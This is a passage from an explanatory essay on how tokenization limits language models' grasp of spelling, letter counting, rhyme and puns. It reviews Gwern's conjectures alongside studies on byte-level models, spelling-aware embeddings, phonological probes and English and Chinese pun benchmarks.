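Zheng and colleagues came closer to answering that question by giving Llama every letter separately, which removed about a fifth of its counting errors. The remaining errors suggest that counting itself is the larger problem. But Llama had learned almost everything from ordinary tokens, and a model trained on letters might have counted them better.

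Gwern distinguishes counting letters from counting words. Tokenization would explain a failure to count six letters, but people also complained that GPT-3 could not keep to six words in its "6 word stories", and GPT-4 continued to fail at tasks that specify a number of words. Hidden letters can hardly explain those failures. Gwern suspects sparsity, meaning that the network skips some of its internal connections and loses information as a result, and considers this a more fundamental problem than tokenization. This is conjecture about GPT-4's internals, but if a model miscounts words, which its tokens do show, some of its mistakes with letters, as in "strawberry", probably have the same cause.

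### Practical tasks and longer reasoning

Few people need a language model to count how often a letter appears in a word, so Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) built ten more practical tasks that depend on single characters in *SubTokenTest*. The tasks include working out a text from a log of keystrokes and backspaces, hiding the digits of a card number, and reading the board in Gomoku, a game of five in a row. They tested nine models, including several that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

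In the keystroke task, the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 recovered 94% and 100% of the texts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 recovered none. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning models' tendency to split tokens into characters in their written reasoning. The model thus spaces out the text itself, much as GPT-3.5 put in its own commas before adding. Each letter is then a separate token, so the model can work on the letters one at a time.

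This method uses many tokens. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 2,102 tokens per problem, against 21 for DeepSeek-V3. The clearest evidence that the extra text matters comes from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that Hou and colleagues ran at low and high effort. The model had the ability to read diagonal lines on the Gomoku board at both levels, but it read them correctly 42% of the time at low effort and 97% at high effort, when it used about six times as many tokens on the Gomoku problems.

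Long reasoning did not help everywhere. GPT-5 got only 40% of the cipher problems exactly right. A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, often did worse than a similar model without that training. Hou and colleagues made it reason for a set number of tokens on problems involving DNA and protein sequences. It improved up to about 2,048 tokens, then got worse as it went back over its work and introduced mistakes. They found this pattern in one small model on one task, so it may not apply to larger models.

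Shorter tokens don't by themselves give a model better access to letters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a benchmark of character-level tasks, random strings broke into tokens of 1.9 characters on average, compared with 3.2 for English text. Yet when Hou and colleagues probed Qwen-2.5-7B, they could read the letters of ordinary words more accurately than those of random strings. The probe used only the last token of each string, so the model had to gather the letters from all the pieces, and it seems to do this better for words it has often seen.

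### Letting models see letters

Gwern thought it was time to abandon byte-pair encoding. Once a window held 60,000 tokens, one could afford to spend 40,000 of them on writing text out in characters. Gwern also suggested some cheaper changes:

- randomizing the tokenizer during training, so that "hug" sometimes arrives as "h" and "ug" or as three letters, and the model learns that these are the same word;
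- encoding a small share of the training text as characters, perhaps 1% or less;
- starting the training on characters and moving gradually to ordinary tokens.

Randomized tokenization already existed in 2020 as BPE dropout, and researchers have since developed other versions. Hou and colleagues report that such methods make a model better at identifying what its tokens contain. Gwern guessed the 1% figure by analogy with the large effect that a little high-quality text can have.

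Byte-level models come closest to Gwern's main proposal. According to Rabe and colleagues, they can match or exceed models with tokens when both train on the same data, but they need far more computation. If a text is split into three times as many units, relating each unit to all the earlier ones takes about nine times the computation, and most of the remaining computation triples. Designs such as MegaByte reduce the computation by grouping bytes inside the network. Gwern considered the extra computation in well-designed models relatively modest, but Rabe and colleagues think the more complex designs are risky for companies to adopt in large training runs. Hou and colleagues note that models without tokens still struggle with character-level tasks, even though they have direct access to every character.

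Rabe and colleagues propose a smaller change. They keep the tokenizer but build the spelling into each token's embedding. For a token *t* whose first 16 bytes are b₁ to b₁₆, the new embedding is

e(t) = ½ · [ e_token(t) + (1/α) · Σᵢ R(bᵢ, i) ]

Here e_token(t) is the usual embedding, and R(bᵢ, i) is a list of numbers for the byte bᵢ, altered according to its position *i*. Without this change, "tar" and "rat" would have the same sum. The constant α keeps the two parts about the same size. The network processes no more tokens than before, so the method adds negligible computation.

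They trained pairs of models with about 40 to 800 million parameters, with and without the change, on the same text in the same order. The new embeddings improved the prediction of text about as much as 8% more computation would have. The largest models also took a spelling test with three solved examples in each prompt:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
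| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

Itzhak and Levy had tried something similar in 2021 and found no benefit. They put spelling into RoBERTa's embeddings before training, and within 1,000 steps the model predicted text no better than one that had started from random numbers. Their method supplied the spelling only once, so later training could overwrite it, whereas Rabe and colleagues supply it every time a token appears. The two results may also be closer than they look, since Rabe and colleagues' largest model improved by only 0.015 on the usual measure of prediction error, and Itzhak and Levy treated differences below 0.01 as negligible.

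Adding the spelling more than doubled the counting score, so missing information about letters must have caused some of the errors. But the model still got almost three quarters of the counts wrong. When asked to reverse a word, both versions usually wrote it forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversing a word requires a step-by-step procedure, which a model of this size does not acquire just because its embeddings contain the letters.

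## Rhymes and puns

To rhyme from text alone, a model has to work out which letters its tokens contain and then which sounds those letters stand for. Putting spaces between letters helps only with the first step. English words can be spelled alike without rhyming, like "cough" and "tough", or rhyme despite different spellings, like "night" and "kite".

### What Gwern saw

Gwern judged GPT-3's rhymes to be roughly at the level of doggerel and found that the model failed when asked for a rhyme for a particular word.

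GPT-3 had the same trouble with puns. After the conversation about cat puns, Gwern showed it three jokes with correct explanations and asked it to explain a fourth, in which the television channel Adult Swim calls its shops "Brick and Morty". Adult Swim broadcasts the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, and the pun is on "brick and mortar". GPT-3 mentioned both phrases but concluded that the joke confused a shop with a brick in a building. Gwern had taken the most probable of up to 20 continuations, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the mistake. GPT-3 then produced more jokes in the same format. In one, a melon says "Cantaloupe", which GPT-3 explained as a pun on "cantaloupe" and "cantaloupes", missing "can't elope".

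Gwern speculated that a model trained on jokes whose sounds it can't perceive might learn that humour is a kind of story that makes sense until it ends in an arbitrary word.

Gwern tried changing the prompt to get better rhymes. The changes included writing rhyming words in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) at the beginnings or ends of lines, adding IPA within lines, and putting spaces between the letters. None of them led to a breakthrough.

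The failure fits the claim that GPT-3 never learned to rhyme, but isn't strong evidence for that claim. An IPA prompt can help only if the model converts English into IPA accurately. GPT-3 had learned some IPA, but another early user found that it could convert English into IPA only roughly. The prompts may have failed at that step, regardless of whether GPT-3 had learned to rhyme. A fair test would have needed a phonetic notation that GPT-3 could process as easily as ordinary text, and none existed.

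### Writing without revision

The same user doubted that tokens were the whole problem. GPT-3 writes one token at a time and can't go back. A poet who has ended a line with "orange" can change it, but GPT-3 has to find a rhyme for it. Unless GPT-3 could choose the rhyming word before writing the rest of the line, it would rhyme badly even if it knew how every word was pronounced.

The user's tests, on the version of GPT-3 in AI Dungeon, only partly support this. When the user supplied the rhyming words, GPT-3 placed them correctly for a few lines but not after that, which looks like a failure to plan. But it also did badly at a task that needs no planning. After a prompt full of groups of rhyming words, only about 40% to 60% of the words it added rhymed. The others ended in the same letters but were pronounced differently. GPT-3 had apparently learned something about the spelling of its tokens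 and then treated spelling as if it were sound.

Russian seemed to offer a cleaner test because GPT-3's tokenizer appeared to split Russian words into single letters, and Russian spelling follows pronunciation fairly closely. GPT-3 rhymed poorly in Russian too, but it may simply have been bad at the language. Russian made up only about 0.18% of its training text, and Gwern estimated that its context window held fewer than 190 Russian words.

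Later research showed that a model writing from left to right can choose a rhyme in advance and write a line that leads up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, they found internal activity representing two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". GPT-3 may have been unable to plan rhymes this way, but if so, writing from left to right doesn't by itself explain why.

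### Probing for knowledge of rhyme

A probe can test for knowledge of rhyme without having the model write anything. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, collected 200 pairs of words that rhyme and 200 that don't, so guessing would be right half the time. They chose rhyming words that differ in their last three letters, which excluded easy pairs such as "procrastination" and "verification". They gave the pairs to several models and trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Then they repeated the test with slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y".

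| Model | Parameters | Best accuracy, ordinary text | Best accuracy, with slashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-small (byte-level) | 300 million | 80.1% | not tested |

ByT5-small did as well as Llama 3.1 on ordinary text with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This is good evidence that ordinary tokens make information about rhyme harder to learn or extract.

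The scores probably overstate what the models have learned, though. With ordinary text, the probe on Llama 3.1 was already right 72.5% of the time at the input layer. The model has not yet combined the last token with any earlier one there, so the probe can't compare two words, and some of its accuracy must have come from the last token alone. With slashes, accuracy at that layer was only 56.3%, so more of the final 85.1% must have come from the model's processing of the pair.

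The GPT-2 result is the most relevant to Gwern's argument, because GPT-3 uses the same tokenizer. The slashes changed only the input, so GPT-2 may already have learned something about how strings of letters sound, which ordinary tokens partly hid. Or the probe may have learned some of this itself from the exposed letters. But the slashes did not reliably help when Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhymed, so, as with spelling, a model may not be able to use everything a probe can extract from it.

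### Syllables and training with IPA

Tokens can also cut across syllables. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch by checking each gap between two letters of a word:

mismatch = (gaps where only one of the two divisions has a cut) / (all gaps)

"Musical" has six gaps between its letters. Its syllables are mu·si·cal, and a tokenizer might cut it into mus·ical. The two divisions differ at three gaps, so the mismatch is 3/6, or 0.5.

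They compared words with no mismatch to words with a mismatch above 0.25. At the best layers of Llama 3.1, a probe explained 94% of the variation in syllable count for the matching words and 79% for the others. But when a word's tokens are exactly its syllables, the probe can get the answer by counting tokens. Predicting the pronunciation is a fairer test, and there the difference was much smaller, 39% against 35%. Words with a large mismatch also have more relatives in other languages, such as German "Musik" for "music", so they may be harder for other reasons.

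Gwern had suggested converting some training text into IPA, so that a model could learn which words sound alike despite their different tokens. Liao and Shi tried something similar by training Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 general conversations and 1,200 exercises on rhyme, syllables and pronunciation. The exercise answers worked through the IPA for each word, while in the conversations Liao and Shi marked up to two words per question and put the IPA for those words before the answer. When tested on words absent from this training data, the model improved at all three kinds of exercise. Its scores fell slightly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (from 69.9% to 68.8%), and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (from 65.3% to 64.4%). The tokenizer stayed the same apart from two new markers for IPA, so better training can make up for some of the pronunciation information missing from the tokens.

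Belouadi and Eger had already tried the more radical solution for verse in *ByGPT5* (2023), training a byte-level model on English and German four-line stanzas labelled with their rhyme scheme, metre and alliteration. It followed requests for these features better than GPT-2 or ChatGPT. Those models were trained on different text, so its use of bytes may not be the only reason it did better.

### Did scaling help?

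Gwern predicted that scaling would improve rhyme only slightly, and at first this held. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was considerably better than GPT-3 overall, but Gwern reports that it still couldn't write rhyming poetry. GPT-4 explained "Brick and Morty" correctly, and Gwern noted that it solved many more puns and rhymes than GPT-3. But it still failed at times, and Gwern thought its mistakes and the examples it came up with showed a lack of real understanding.

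Models from 2024 and 2025 rhyme well enough that the prediction looks wrong. Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, describe GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as "perfectly capable of writing rhymed poetry". All three use multi-letter tokens. They also differ from GPT-3 in their training, so size can't explain all of the improvement. But Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on *Phun-Bench*, a set of tests on the sounds of Chinese, and found that performance improved consistently with size.

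Gwern's later, milder view, that larger models rhyme better because they memorize more rhyming pairs, is harder to dismiss. A model that relies on memorized pairs should write rhymes better than it recognizes them, because it can limit its own poems to pairs it has memorized, while other poems may use pairs it hasn't.

Plecháč and colleagues found such a difference. They asked the three models to list the rhymes in 100 poems in each of seven languages and compared the lists with those of two experts, using a score that is 1 when two lists match exactly. For English, the experts' lists scored 0.88 against each other, and the models' lists scored between 0.57 and 0.67 against the experts'. RhymeTagger, a much simpler program that uses phonetic transcriptions and learns from word pairs that recur at the ends of lines, reached 0.86. The models missed the rhyme between "praise" and "days", and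 grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share only a final "e".

Some errors had nothing to do with sound. One model treated a ballad as a series of couplets and paired "head" with "stallion". The test also required a model to keep track of many lines and return a list in a fixed format. The low scores therefore don't show how much of the problem was pronunciation, but grouping words by a silent "e" is hard to explain except as a pronunciation problem.

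### Rhyming with a chance to revise

Results from models that can check their work give some support to the rival explanation, that GPT-3 failed at rhyme because it couldn't revise. Yue and colleagues gave models a line from a Chinese song and asked for a sentence that rhymed with it. GPT-4o succeeded 82.7% of the time when only the last syllable had to rhyme, but 7.2% of the time when the last two did. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 97.0% and 84.8% of the time.

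In Modern Greek, revision made an even larger difference. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina, 2026) tested three models on writing short poems with a particular type of rhyme. No model met the requirements in more than 3.8% of its poems. The researchers then added a program that checked the sounds and reported errors, such as stress on the wrong syllable, and let the models try up to 15 times. Claude 3.7's success rate rose from 3.8% to 73.1%, and GPT-4o's from 0% to 42.3%.

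These low starting scores can understate how well the models rhymed in Greek, because the checker rejected good rhymes of the wrong type. For example, it rejected a pair from Claude 3.7 because the consonants before the rhyming vowels also matched. The scores also come from only 26 requests. Some pairs didn't rhyme at all, though, and the best model correctly identified the type of an existing rhyme only 53.8% of the time. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina suspect both the tokenizers, which can split syllables, and Greek spelling, which has several ways to write the vowel "ee", but their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

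A model that revises still needs a way to tell whether words rhyme. In Greek, the checking program did this, while DeepSeek-R1 had to rely on its own knowledge. Planning and pronunciation therefore both make rhyming difficult, and tokenization may still be a problem even if a model performs better after revision.

### English puns

In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the reader has to notice "sail" and think of "sale". Models are better at finding the word on the page than the word it sounds like. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I See What You Did There* with captioned pictures, such as two pears holding hands over the words "We make a great pear". Among the puns on sound that it recognized, GPT-5.1 named the written word 98.8% of the time and the word it sounds like 87.8%. When a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had to explain the puns, its scores were 90.1% and 40.7%.

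This gap alone doesn't show that a model is bad at sounds. The model can copy "pear" from the caption but has to come up with "pair" itself, which would be harder even with perfect knowledge of pronunciation.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *PunGraph* that when Qwen-2.5-7B misidentified the unwritten word in a pun, its answer usually didn't sound much like the written one. They then offered the model similar-sounding words from a network built largely on a pronunciation dictionary, and its score on a standard set of puns rose from 37.5 to 59.2 out of 100. Only wrong answers got this second try, which inflates the gain. But without the dictionary's links, the same procedure reached only 46.8, so information about sound did help.

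Language models have trouble with the meaning of puns as well as the sound. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, had native speakers examine 80 wrong answers from GPT-4o. In 50, the model had proposed two words that weren't similar enough for a pun, and in 66 it had relied on a meaning that the sentence didn't support. Some answers contained both errors.

They also spoiled puns by replacing the key word. For example, they changed "dragon" to "brag gone" in a pun that long fairy tales "have a tendency to dragon" ("drag on"). GPT-4o correctly rejected only 33% of the puns they had spoiled with similar-sounding nonsense, its worst result for any kind of replacement. It may have relied on the similarity in sound or spelling even though the sentence no longer made sense. Zangari and Marcuzzo consider tokenization a likely cause of the errors with word pairs, but did not test this.

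### Puns that no tokenizer can spell out

Chinese helps separate the effect of hidden letters from that of missing sounds. Parts of a character may hint at its pronunciation, but a character doesn't spell out its sound as an alphabetic word does, so splitting Chinese text into single characters wouldn't show a model how the text sounds.

Even so, the models had learned the pronunciations. When Yue and colleagues asked them to write characters in pinyin, the official system for spelling Chinese in Latin letters, the models generally did better than people. But they had the same trouble with puns as in English. All the models found the written word in at least 90% of the puns, but even DeepSeek-R1 recovered the similar-sounding word in only 81.3%, and GPT-4o in 71.2%.

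Another test removed the need to understand a joke. Yue and colleagues took common four-character idioms and replaced characters with others that sound the same, which turned the idioms into nonsense. People recovered nearly all of the originals. The models did this much less well in one step than one would expect from their success at each half of the task:

| Model | Nonsense to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Nonsense to idiom in one step |
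|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 95.6% | 82.6% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

If GPT-4o did the two halves of the task one after the other, it would be right about 94% of the time (0.996 × 0.946). It therefore had the necessary knowledge but often failed to combine it in one step. GPT-3.5 had a similar hidden ability, since it could add long numbers once it had put in the commas. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote out the pinyin in its reasoning without being told to.

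So a model can miss a pun even when the text has no letters for the tokenizer to hide. Gwern's explanation is therefore incomplete, because part of the difficulty is that text represents sound only indirectly. Despite the Chinese results, tokens could still cause failures in English, where letters carry some information about sound and tokens conceal it. Yue and colleagues chose Chinese partly because English spelling would have given the models clues.

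Even a phonetic spelling can mislead a model. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes rhymed *qù* with *gǔ* because pinyin writes their different vowels with the same letter, "u". Yue and colleagues also played recordings to models that accept audio and asked which words sounded most alike. These models did better on some comparisons and worse on others, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash often transcribed the recordings and then compared the pinyin.
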